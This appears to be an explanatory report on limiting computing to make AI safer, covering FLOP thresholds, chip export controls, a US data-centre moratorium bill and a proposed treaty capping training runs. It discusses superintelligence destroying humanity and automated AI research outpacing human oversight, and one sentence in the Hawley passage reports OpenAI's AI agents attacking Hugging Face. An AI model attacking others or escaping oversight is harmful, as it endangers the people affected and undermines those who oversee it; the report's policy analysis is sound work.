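# Restricting computing to make AI safer: what the limits cover and what they cost

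## How AI uses computing and where a limit can be set

Limits on computing are among the most widely discussed proposals for making advanced artificial intelligence (AI) safer. Building a leading AI system can take tens of thousands of specialised chips running for weeks, and serving it to the public takes even more chips, so whoever controls the chips has some control over which systems exist and how people use them. The proposals range from requiring developers to test and report on any system built with more than a set amount of computing to banning large training runs worldwide, possibly for decades.

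Supporters of strict limits believe that AI much more capable than people could cause a catastrophe, up to human extinction, and that nobody yet knows how to prevent it. Critics expect such limits to hold back medicine, science and economic growth, and many doubt that governments could enforce them. Governments have already based some rules on computing. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 places extra duties on developers of the largest models, and a 2023 US executive order, since revoked, imposed similar reporting rules.

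### Operations, chips and training runs

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, together with instructions for doing arithmetic on them. One arithmetic operation is a FLOP, short for floating-point operation. Engineers measure the total computing a task took in FLOP and computing speed in FLOP per second. The totals are so large that they are written as powers of ten. For example, 10^24 is a one followed by twenty-four zeros, and 10^25 is ten times as large.

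AI chips are processors that carry out huge numbers of these operations at the same time. The usual unit of computing capacity is the H100-equivalent, which equals the capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip. Developers wire thousands of chips together into clusters in data centres.

AI companies use clusters for pretraining, post-training, inference and research experiments. In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model predicts the next fragment of a text, and software compares the prediction with the real text and adjusts the parameters slightly to make the right answer more likely. This repeats over trillions of fragments, called tokens. Post-training then changes the model's behaviour or skills. Much of it is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever scored well. Models pick up much of their skill at science problems and coding at this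 stage, as Anthropic's chief science officer Kaplan explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). A model's training compute is the total FLOP used in pretraining and post-training. Inference is running the finished model to get answers or work from it. Research experiments are the many trial runs in which a company tests methods before it commits to a large run.

*Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100 chips at the end of 2025, seventeen times its capacity two years earlier. OpenAI used roughly half of its computing that year for inference and the other half for research and training. In 2024 research and training had the larger share, most of which went to experiments rather than final training runs. A rule about final training runs therefore covers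 only a small part of a company's computing.

### Why more computing makes models more capable

Training compute depends on the size of the model and the amount of text it is trained on. A common rule of thumb is six FLOP per parameter per token. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so the estimate is 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which matches Epoch AI's figure.

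A bigger model can learn more patterns, and more text contains more patterns to learn. Prediction error, or loss, falls smoothly as both grow, though each further cut of the same proportion takes several times as much computing as the one before. Models with lower loss tend to perform better on practical tasks. The relationship between computing and performance is regular enough that Epoch AI uses a model's test scores to estimate its undisclosed training compute. When it tried this on models whose training compute it already knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Developers have acted on this pattern by using more computing. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the highest capability yet reached, has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

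A model's abilities depend on methods and data as well as computing. Better algorithms get more out of each operation, and the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, thinks this gain may be tenfold a year or more. A model also learns more per token from well-chosen text. Transformer reported in *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that Elon Musk's company xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, yet assessments did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Some observers suspect that xAI lacked methods its rivals had found through experiments.

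### A worked conversion

Sixteen H100 chips are a useful example because a small company could buy them for about $500,000 in 2025. One H100 can perform about 2 × 10^15 operations per second in 8-bit arithmetic, a coarse number format that speeds up training. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so this example assumes that each H100 does useful work at half that rate, or 10^15 FLOP per second.

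- Sixteen chips: 16 × 10^15 = 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP per second.
- One week: 604,800 seconds × 1.6 × 10^16 ≈ 10^22 FLOP.
- Time to reach 10^24 FLOP: 10^24 ÷ (1.6 × 10^16) = 62.5 million seconds, or about two years.

This figure depends a good deal on the assumed speed. In the more precise 16-bit format, with 40% of the chips' capacity doing useful work, it rises from two years to five.

The totals of 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP come from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which proposes monitoring training runs worldwide above the lower figure and forbidding runs above the higher one. Today's frontier models take far more computing than either. According to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 (*Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, 2026), Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, disclosed in December 2026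 that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had each taken less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and many of them far less. backslashN pointed out on the forum LessWrong that this figure includes post-training (*backslashN's Shortform*, 2026). Some models may have taken more than 10^26 FLOP. In a reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov used a guess of 3 × 10^26 for Claude Fable 5.0, one of Anthropic's largest models.

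| Training run or legal line | Training compute (FLOP) | Time on 16 H100s | Time on 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring line, Scher and colleagues | 10^22 | 1 week | under 2 minutes |
| Cap, Scher and colleagues | 10^24 | 2 years | 3 hours |
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | 4 × 10^24 | 8 years | 11 hours |
| gpt-oss-120B (2025) | 5 × 10^24 | 10 years | 14 hours |
| EU AI Act threshold | 10^25 | 20 years | 28 hours |
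| GPT-4 (2023) | 2.1 × 10^25 | 42 years | 2.4 days |
| Most Claude models of 2026 | below 10^26 | under 200 years | under 12 days |
| Claude Fable 5.0 (outside guess) | 3 × 10^26 | 600 years | 5 weeks |
| Grok 4 (2025) | 5 × 10^26 | 1,000 years | 8 weeks |

Both time columns assume 10^15 useful FLOP per second from each chip. The DeepSeek and gpt-oss figures come from Scher and colleagues, and the GPT-4 and Grok 4 figures come from Epoch AI. In mid-2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run. The Anthropic disclosure surprised many people who follow these numbers. Epoch AI had extrapolated from earlier trends to project about thirty models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, but some of the most capable models of 2026 now appear to be below that level.

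### Six places to set a limit

A government can act first at the factory, by restricting AI chip production or withholding the machines that make the chips. It can act next at the point of sale. In October 2022 and again in October 2023, the US Commerce Department restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, and its controls also cover chipmaking equipment. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that the rules themselves provide no way to check where a chip goes after it is sold. Stewart reported in *The Epoch Brief* (2026) that trade data suggest smugglers moved $3 billion of chips into China through Malaysia.

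The third place to set a limit is the data centre. New York has paused permits for the largest new ones and fourteen US states are considering moratoriums, according to IFP. A rule can also apply only to clusters above a certain speed. The revoked US order required reports on clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations a second, which is 100,000 H100s at the rate used above.

Limits on factories, sales and buildings affect every user of AI chips. The leading AI companies probably account for less than half of the world's AI computing. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together accounted for 20% to 30% at the end of 2025, and the AI laboratories of Google and Meta for roughly another 15%. Much of the rest serves cloud customers and the recommender systems that choose what people see online.

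The size of a training run is a narrower target, and a rule about it can take two forms. A trigger threshold is an amount of compute above which the developer has certain duties but may still train the model. The EU's AI Act sets one at 10^25 FLOP. Above that amount, the law presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, and its developer must assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. A training cap, such as the one in the table, forbids training runs that use more than a set amount of compute.

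The fifth option is an allocation limit, which limits the share of its computing an AI company may use for a given purpose, such as research by its own AI systems. Finally, a rule can govern the use of a finished model. Cloud providers might have to verify their customers' identities, or a law might forbid inference on particular subjects. One example in IFP's discussion is research that makes viruses more dangerous.

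### Why regulators look to computing

AI development needs ideas, data and computing, and only computing is hard to copy. A researcher who changes companies can take a new training method with her, and a dataset or finished model fits on a few drives. Ansari, drawing on earlier work in the field, lists three useful properties of computing. Authorities can detect it, because large training runs use a lot of power in a fixed place. They can exclude people from it, because export licences and cloud contracts govern access to advanced chips. They can also measure it, unlike the quality of an idea.

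Large chip purchases are also difficult to hide because they are expensive. Based on what sixteen H100s cost in 2025, 100,000 would cost about $3 billion.

The strongest practical reason for limiting computing is that the supply chain is concentrated. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of the advanced ones, and TSMC depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML makes. The finished chips are also concentrated, with about 72% of the AI computing capacity added worldwide since 2022 in the United States and about 10% in China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. A few governments acting together could therefore track most chips from the factory to the building where they run. Ansari warns that this concentration is weakening, and that the opportunity to use it may disappear in about the time it would take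 to develop the monitoring hardware that treaties need.

Detecting a cluster is easier than knowing what it is doing. Ansari reports that software monitoring power draw, network traffic and chip activity has identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model, but nobody has systematically tested it against an operator who disguises the work. Existing laws avoid this problem by relying on developers' own figures. A count of operations is a proxy for capability rather than a direct measure of danger, and it becomes less reliable whenever a better method achieves the same capability with fewer operations.

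### Automated AI research

AI systems increasingly do that search for better methods themselves. Using AI to build better AI is called automated AI research, or recursive self-improvement, and much of the recent interest in limits comes from the fear that it will move too fast for humans to oversee. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing, which means deliberately controlling how fast frontier capabilities advance, without necessarily stopping them.

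The most direct evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. In November 2026 it published an investigation for which it had unusual access to Anthropic's internal data. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the gain. Outsiders can check little of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

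METR's public tests support the same conclusion. They measure a model's time horizon, which is how long a task takes a skilled human when the model succeeds at it half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that the horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, or about every 131 days counting only models since 2023. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) extended the tests with much longer tasks, and some capabilities were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The growth rate is more certain than any single horizon estimate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less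 than 10%, but that the horizons themselves could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3.

AI models do worse on tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically. METR asked models to design new evaluations, a routine task for its own researchers, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America, though the newest models had risen from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" within a year. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) finds a similar gap in internal company data. It compares the task lengths implied by benchmark trends with those that OpenAI and Google report from real work inside the companies. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark figures were 33 times OpenAI's and 41 times Google's.

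As evidence against a general speed-up, IFP cites Epoch AI's independent benchmarking, which showed no recent acceleration in capability as of August 2026. IFP adds that even full automation might only sustain the present trend, because shortages of computing or data could hold progress back, or because gains in mathematics and code might not carry over to messier work. Since then, Bogaart and colleagues have reported that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record in November on Epoch AI's capability index, above the earlier trend for reasoning models, though one model is weak evidence of a new trend. Where Epoch AI has found acceleration, it is concentrated in programming and mathematics. These findings are all consistent with a real speed-up, at least at one company, in research work that can be checked, but there is much less support for an equal speed-up across everything AI does.

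How far automated research can go depends partly on computing, since automated researchers need chips both to run and to test their ideas. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that a doubling of speed, driven largely by extra AI labour, rules out the view that a shortage of computing for experiments would stop such gains almost immediately. The shortage could still hold back progress later, in which case limits on research computing would slow automated research considerably. The limits would have much less effect if AI systems learn to need fewer and smaller experiments.

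## How safety-specific measures differ from general restrictions on computing

A safety-specific measure applies because of a stated danger and ends when someone shows that the danger is absent or under control. For example, an order grounding one type of aircraft after a crash ends when the manufacturer fixes the fault. A general restriction limits computing by quantity, place or hardware, whatever the computing is for. A county's ban on new data centres, for example, applies to those that would store hospital records as well as those that would run chatbots.

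### Four questions for sorting rules

Few rules on AI fit either definition completely. Four questions help to place a rule between them:

1. What danger does the rule name?
2. Does removing the danger lift the rule?
3. Does the rule leave harmless computing alone?
4. Does dangerous work that needs little computing escape the rule?

The other questions can be answered only if the danger is fairly precise. An evaluator can test whether a model would help an amateur make a virus, but nobody could show that "the dangers of AI" had been eliminated. Rules that address a precise danger unrelated to how AI systems behave, such as higher electricity bills, may be good rules, but they are not AI safety measures.

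Rules also differ in how they end. A rule might stop applying to a developer once it passes a test or an official grants it a waiver, or the rule might remain until a legislature passes a new law. A rule that only a new law can end may outlast the danger by years, because legislators have many reasons besides the danger to act or not to act.

A rule based on the quantity of computing can restrict harmless work such as weather forecasting and still miss a dangerous model that took little computing to make. IFP describes adversarial distillation, in which a company makes a capable model cheaply by training it on the outputs of a stronger one. The company skips most of the expensive reinforcement learning that the stronger model's developer paid for. If the stronger model has dangerous skills, some may carry over to the copy, and a limit on training compute would hardly affect it.

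The answers to the four questions are matters of degree, and a rule that does badly on all of them may still be worth having. A general restriction is often easier to enforce, and someone who thinks a catastrophe is likely may accept that it stops some harmless work. IFP's criteria for near-term policy overlap with the questions. IFP wants rules to target only activities that could cause serious and irreversible harm, and to slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible. It also wants them to cost little if the danger never appears, to avoid penalising cautious companies and countries, and to avoid creating a regulator that others could misuse. A rule could do well on all four questions and still cost too much or create a regulator that is open to misuse.

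### Trigger thresholds and training caps

People often confuse trigger thresholds with training caps because both are measured in FLOP. Suppose a developer plans a training run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP, about what GPT-4 took. That is above the EU AI Act's threshold, so the developer takes on extra duties but may still train the model. It is also above the cap in the treaty that Scher and colleagues propose, so the treaty would prohibit the run however thoroughly the developer tested the model. The treaty's lower threshold, where monitoring begins, is a trigger threshold because crossing it is not itself forbidden.

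Under a trigger threshold, developers whose models exceed a set amount of computing must check them for danger. If legislators set the threshold too low, some developers do unnecessary testing. A cap blocks models above the limit without checking whether they are dangerous, so a cap that is too low can deprive people of a model that may be harmless. A trigger threshold is therefore better than a cap on two criteria, whether the restriction lifts and whether it spares harmless computing. The European threshold creates only a presumption of risk, which a developer can contest, and the European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing such a risk. Exemptions can make a cap more like a safety-specific measure.

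A safety-specific measure can also work as a general restriction, or the reverse, depending on what developers can still do above the compute threshold. For example, a law might require anyone training a model with more than 10^26 FLOP to first prove that the model can never cause a catastrophe. No accepted method of proving this exists, so the law would work as a cap, even though it formally imposes only a duty. A cap with easily obtained waivers, on the other hand, would work as a licensing system.

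Trigger thresholds and caps both go out of date as methods improve. If efficiency rose tenfold a year, which IFP thinks is possible, a capability that takes 10^25 FLOP this year would take 10^24 next year and 10^23 the year after. A threshold or cap fixed at 10^25 FLOP would soon miss models as capable as those it was written to cover. Legislators could keep lowering the limit, but it would then cover more and more ordinary work.

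### Two identical data centres

Two hypothetical data centres show how much the choice of rule matters. Both are in the same country, and each has 20,000 H100 chips and the same power supply. An AI company is using one to train a frontier model, and at the rate in the earlier table it could reach 10^25 FLOP in about six days. A weather service is using the other to run forecasts.

| Rule | Does it treat the two centres differently? | What officials would need to know |
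|---|---|---|
| Limit on chip production | No | How many chips the factories make |
| Export control by destination | No | Which country the chips go to |
| Ban on large new data centres | No | What developers are building and how much power it needs |
| Reporting duty for fast clusters | No | How fast the cluster is |
| Trigger threshold or cap for AI training | Yes | What the chips are computing, and the total FLOP |
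| Allocation limit | Yes | How the company divides its computing between purposes |
| Rule on the use of a finished model | Yes | What people are asking the model to do |

Safety-specific rules that leave a weather service's computing unrestricted all depend on information from inside the data center, which is harder to get than a count of chips. Much of the appeal of general restrictions is that they can rely on information that is easier to get.

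Within one country, the law can fill the gap. A government can require each operator to declare what it is doing and punish false declarations, and IFP thinks that domestic enforcement of this kind may already be feasible without new technology. Rival countries would want stronger proof. The software described earlier, which recognises AI training from power draw and network traffic, is one candidate. IFP lists several others:

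- Secure mechanisms built into the chips could confirm facts about how the chips are being used.
- An inspector could rerun a small sample of the computations and check that the results match.
- An AI system that both sides trust could examine the private records, report only whether anyone had broken the agreement, and then erase its memory.

None of these is ready for use. IFP optimistically estimates that barely 50 people worldwide work on the problem. Without better tools, countries that wanted an agreement today would probably have to rely on large-scale inspections or shutting down data centres, and IFP warns that pacing could become "a euphemism for pausing".

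The two centres are harder to tell apart if the weather service replaces its physics simulation with a neural network trained on past weather. Both would then be training AI models on the same kind of chips, and their power use may differ little. A rule for "AI training" would cover both. The EU's law avoids this by covering only general-purpose models, so an official has to check the training data or what the finished model can do.

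### The AI Data Center Moratorium Act

A bill before the US Congress responds to fears about AI with a general restriction on computing. Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) as S. 4214 in March. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, introduced the House version, H.R. 9442, in June with nine cosponsors, according to her office's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). LegiScan's bill-tracking page, *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), lists no action on either version beyond referral to committee.

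From the day it became law, the bill would ban building or upgrading AI data centres, including work already under way. Existing centres could keep running. A site counts as an AI data centre if its operator uses it to develop or run AI models "at scale", which the bill does not define. A site also counts if it can draw more than 20 megawatts and either supplies at least 20 kilowatts to a single server rack or uses liquid cooling.

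This alternative definition covers any kind of computing. An H100 needs roughly 1.4 kilowatts once servers and cooling are included, so the weather service's 20,000 chips would draw about 28 megawatts, and the service could not expand. Nat Purser of the advocacy group Public Knowledge makes the same objection in Asterisk's *Pausing isn't policy*. Two ordinary eight-chip servers in one rack would pass the 20-kilowatt mark, and many cloud and business data centres have racks like these. AI made up only about a quarter of all data-centre work in 2025.

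To lift the halt, Congress would have to pass one or more laws that met eight conditions, and one of those laws would have to end the moratorium expressly. Only one condition concerns the safety of AI systems. It requires the federal government to review and approve AI products before release, so that they do not threaten people's health, privacy, civil rights or "the future of humanity". Two conditions concern workers: policies to prevent job losses from AI, and a share of AI companies' wealth for the public. The other five apply to later data centres, which must:

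- not raise consumers' electricity bills;
- not worsen climate change or harm the environment;
- have the consent of the communities affected;
- receive no government subsidy; and
- create union jobs.

An AI company could not end the halt on construction by showing that its models were safe. Even if Congress created a strict system of safety review, the halt would continue until legislators had also dealt with wages, subsidies and electricity prices.

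The bill's findings emphasize AI risk more than its conditions do. They cite the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI wipes out humanity, the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, and a later call to prohibit superintelligence. The reporting duties have little to do with AI risk. The Energy Department would publish quarterly reports on each centre's water, energy, emissions, noise, wages and finances, but none of the eleven required items covers what the centre is computing.

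Supporters see the halt as leverage. Ocasio-Cortez blames the absence of federal law for existing harms, including sexual deepfakes and higher electricity bills. She wants expansion to stop until a framework can address what she calls AI's "existential harm". In *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, Sanders's office describes the bill as a reasonable pause in AI development to keep humanity safe. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, argues for federal action in *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers*. One new centre can raise bills across a whole utility region, and when a town resists, developers sometimes move the project to a neighbouring district with weaker protections. A national halt would also not depend on verification technology that is still unfinished, because inspectors can see a construction site.

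IFP calls a ban on AI data centres draconian. A ban would slow AI research, but it would also prevent people from using new computing capacity to solve other problems. IFP adds that if rivals kept building, the United States would have less influence in negotiations with them over automated AI research. It instead proposes special industrial zones in communities that choose to take part. Developers would negotiate binding benefits with their hosts, such as direct payments or school funding, and would pay for new power generation and grid upgrades. This plan addresses local complaints about data centres but not dangerous models, which IFP leaves to other proposals on testing and transparency.

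Some people who fear an AI catastrophe also oppose the moratorium. *Sanders's Data Center Moratorium Is Risky Strategy for AI*, a post on LessWrong written before Sanders published the bill, predicts that a year-long freeze might delay frontier AI by only a few months, because companies would put more effort into research using the chips they already have. Its author would prefer a treaty banning superintelligence, and worries that the public will come to see AI safety as a partisan environmental cause. By contrast, a reader who replied to Purser thought that voters who came to the issue through electricity prices or jobs might start to take AI risk seriously if AI safety advocates took their concerns seriously.

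The prediction of a short delay is plausible if the freeze is short. At the rate used in the earlier table, a tenth of the chips OpenAI had at the end of 2025 could perform 10^26 FLOP in a week, more than most of Anthropic's 2026 models took to train. A longer freeze would have a larger effect, since OpenAI's capacity had been growing about fourfold a year. The bill also bans upgrades, which would make it harder to get around the freeze by putting newer chips in old buildings, but it does not define an upgrade.

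Another point of dispute is how much construction would move abroad. Purser cites Singapore, which paused new data centres between 2019 and 2022 while building continued across the region. Microsoft, Google and Amazon have since committed billions of dollars to Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia. To prevent such a shift, the bill would require the Commerce Department to block exports of chips, computers and networking equipment for large-scale AI to any country without comparable laws. Those laws would have to include the conditions on workers and subsidies, and probably no country has a full set. Purser objects that the United States would use its limited influence over the chip supply to push domestic priorities, many of them unrelated to AI safety, on other countries.

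Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri separately called for a federal moratorium on data centres in November 2026, the first Republican senator to do so (Merino, 2026, *In first for a GOP senator, Hawley calls for data center moratorium*, Washington Examiner). His spokesperson said the halt would last until Congress passed a bill of rights guaranteeing taxpayers no rate increases. Hawley's proposal has a more clearly defined danger than Sanders's and a simpler condition for ending the halt, but the danger is higher electricity prices. He has pursued AI risks by other means. According to Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026), he opened an investigation of OpenAI after its AI agents attacked the company Hugging Face in July. To address electricity prices, he also cosponsored the GRID Act, which would require data centres to have their own power sources.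 The bill targets that danger more narrowly than his moratorium does, because a centre with its own power could go ahead at once.

Support for a halt has grown since Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the midterm elections. On November 17, a group of current and incoming House Democrats urged passage of the Sanders bill. Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026) quotes several of them on energy costs, pollution and health. One, Jim McGovern of Massachusetts, also accused the White House of being "asleep at the switch" on AI. Economist Matt Hasan told Newsweek that many politicians who want data centres to pay their own way would not vote to stop construction nationally. He thinks AI companies should pay for the infrastructure they need but calls a nationwide halt "blunt and economically costly".

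Local moratoriums on data centres are already common. In *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight*, Brookings, a Washington research institution, counts at least 100 localities that have approved one. It accepts that a pause can give a community time to negotiate benefits or decide whether it wants a data centre, but does not expect local pauses to slow the national build-out.

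### The old limit on computer exports

The United States has tried before to control dangerous computing by limiting hardware performance. During the Cold War and afterwards, it restricted exports of fast computers because foreign governments could use them to design nuclear weapons and missiles or to break codes. In the 1990s officials measured speed in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. Rules that took effect in January 1996 sorted countries into four tiers. Exporters could sell almost any computer to close allies and almost none to a few countries under embargo. They needed a licence to sell computers above a set speed to a group that included China, Russia, India and Pakistan, and the threshold was lower for military buyers than for civilian ones.

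The limits did not last, because ordinary computers kept reaching them:

| Rule or announcement | Limit for military buyers (MTOPS) | Limit for civilian buyers (MTOPS) |
|---|---|---|
| January 1996 | 2,000 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 6,500 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 12,500 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 |

In six years, the military limit rose 95-fold and the civilian limit 27-fold. Congress had slowed increases with a 1997 law that required exporters to notify the government before selling machines above 2,000 MTOPS to these countries. The president could raise that figure only after giving Congress 180 days' notice. While one increase was pending in 1999, Apple released the Power Mac G4, a desktop computer fast enough to fall under the controls. In an advertisement showing tanks around the machine, Apple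 boasted that the government had classified a personal computer as a weapon.

The control was aimed at a specific danger, and until August 2000 it treated military and civilian buyers differently, which a pure limit on speed would not have done. Its weakness was that it relied on a computer's speed to judge the danger. American laboratories had designed much of the US nuclear arsenal on computers slower than a 1999 desktop, so a state with slow computers could still do dangerous work. Buyers could also connect many legal computers into a cluster faster than any single machine the rule prohibited. The limit also covered more office and university computers every year. Raising it reduced the harm to ordinary trade but let military buyers get faster machines.

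In 2006 the Commerce Department replaced MTOPS with another unit, and it has raised the limit in that unit several times since. A single H100 is more than a hundred times faster than the 2002 limit, even in the high-precision arithmetic that the old rules were written for.

### Today's controls on AI chips

The current controls also use a performance threshold, but whether they restrict a chip above it depends on where the chip is going. An American company can buy any number of Nvidia's best chips for any lawful purpose, while a buyer in China may need a US export licence for a single one. If the weather service in the thought experiment were in Shanghai and the AI company in Texas, the controls would restrict the weather service but not the frontier training run.

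The Commerce Department scores chips by total processing performance, which is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so it scores about 16,000. For years, officials reviewed applications to export such chips to China under a presumption of denial, meaning they would normally refuse. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed this in January for chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200, which has the same processing speed as the H100 but more memory. Officials now review applications case by case if the chip scores below 21,000 and its memory moves data at less than 6,500 gigabytes per second.

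Exporters must meet several conditions, including sufficient supply for American buyers, independent testing in the United States, checks on the customer and safeguards against remote access, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. The government also takes a 25% fee, according to a legal analysis on JD Supra. The easier review covers only shipments from the United States. Officials still presume denial if the same chip goes to China from a third country or changes hands within China, according to the law firm Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026).

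The Bureau of Industry and Security justifies the controls by citing the need to maintain American technological superiority and the security benefits of leading in AI. It treats a rival's strength as the danger, so a Chinese company cannot escape the controls by proving that its model is safe. Customer checks make the controls somewhat more specific, since officials can refuse a military buyer and approve a commercial one.

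IFP has published estimates of what the controls achieve. American and allied companies can make 50 to 100 times as much AI computing power as China can, which IFP attributes largely to restrictions on chipmaking equipment. The US advantage in the computing each country can actually use is only about tenfold. The capacity figures from Bogaart and colleagues suggest a slightly smaller gap, of about sevenfold. IFP gives four reasons why so much of the production advantage disappears:

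- Washington has approved sales of powerful chips such as the H200.
- Smugglers bring in restricted ones.
- Officials do not enforce limits on foreign factories that may be making chips for Chinese buyers through intermediaries.
- Chinese companies can legally rent the best American chips through cloud services abroad.

The main weakness of a rule based on destination is that a Chinese company can use chips through the cloud without bringing them into China. The White House has said that Kimi K3, which IFP describes as the best current Chinese model, was trained on advanced Nvidia chips in Thailand. IFP supports a bill that would require chips to verify their location, but a location check wouldn't flag these chips, because they were where their owner had declared them. Only a rule about customers or training runs would cover this case.

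According to IFP, the tenfold computing advantage gives American models a lead of about eight months. This is roughly consistent with training efficiency improving tenfold a year, which would let a developer with a tenth of the computing match a rival's result about a year later. The estimate doesn't isolate the effect of the controls, since American companies might have been ahead without them. IFP favours tighter rules, which it believes could raise the computing advantage above a hundredfold and add several months to the lead. It believes stopping adversarial distillation could add about seven more months.

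Purser accepts that chip controls help in the short run but warns that they push China to design more efficient chips and build its own supply chain. IFP argues that China's limited chip production still depends on American and allied equipment, so tighter controls on that equipment would slow its progress towards independence. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of the controls, argued in a Bureau of Industry and Security statement that H200 sales to China would strengthen the American technology industry. IFP objects that chips are scarce, so each one sent to China is one fewer for American users. The condition on domestic supply addresses this objection if officials enforce it strictly.

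A longer lead makes AI safer only if someone uses the time to reduce risks. IFP hopes that American companies with a comfortable lead would move computing from automated research to safety work, but the export controls do not require this. The time can also be short. IFP expected Chinese organisations to be able to widely deploy a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos by the end of 2026, which would leave the United States about four months to strengthen its defences against cyberattacks.

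## A worldwide cap on the size of training runs

Export controls leave American companies free to train models of any size, whereas a worldwide training cap would bind every country and company. One of the most detailed proposals is the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. MIRI published the draft in November 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* (May 2026) is a shorter guide to its fifteen articles.

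The treaty is meant to prevent artificial superintelligence, which it defines as AI so far beyond human ability that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The proposal argues that AI companies are not on track to make such a system safe. Many experts put the chance that AI causes human extinction at around 10%, and the proposal argues that governments accept far less risk from other technologies, such as nuclear power.

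They think the halt has to be worldwide because others would overtake anyone who stopped alone. If only the United States stopped, they estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but let other countries continue, the next competitor might need a couple of years to catch up. The United States and China would therefore lead the treaty together. They would form its Executive Council, each with a veto, and a technical body under the council would run inspections and adjust the limits.

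### The four limits and the reasons for them

The treaty has three limits on training and one on hardware:

- A training run above 10^22 FLOP needs approval, and inspectors monitor it.
- No training run may exceed 10^24 FLOP.
- No post-training run may exceed 10^23 FLOP. This limit is mainly for models that existed before the treaty.
- Owners must keep any cluster more powerful than 16 H100-equivalents at a declared site that inspectors can visit.

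Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. Testing it afterwards would be too late, because the dangerous model would already exist. They don't claim to know how much computing a dangerous model would take. They chose 10^24 FLOP because they expected models trained with that much computing and 2025 methods to be safe, and they wanted some margin in case methods improved.

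This cap is below the amount of computing used to train good models in 2025. DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, both somewhat behind the frontier, used four or five times the cap. Arms treaties have set limits below existing levels before. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 made the United States and other naval powers scrap dozens of large warships.

Algorithmic progress would shrink the margin, as it does with any fixed threshold. The authors cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a developer in December 2026 could match DeepSeek-R1 with about 5 × 10^23 FLOP, half the cap. A capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would fit under the cap in about four years, which is why the treaty also restricts research.

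The post-training limit exists because no treaty could take back the models people already have. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP, and anyone could download many of them. A government could still try to stop people from making those models much more capable through post-training.

Monitoring would begin at 10^22 FLOP because hobbyists are unlikely to reach that amount by accident, and models of that size had so far seemed harmless. Checks on medium-sized runs would also show officials whether methods were still improving despite the research rules. If they were, the technical body could lower the limits. Its head, the Director-General, could do so immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

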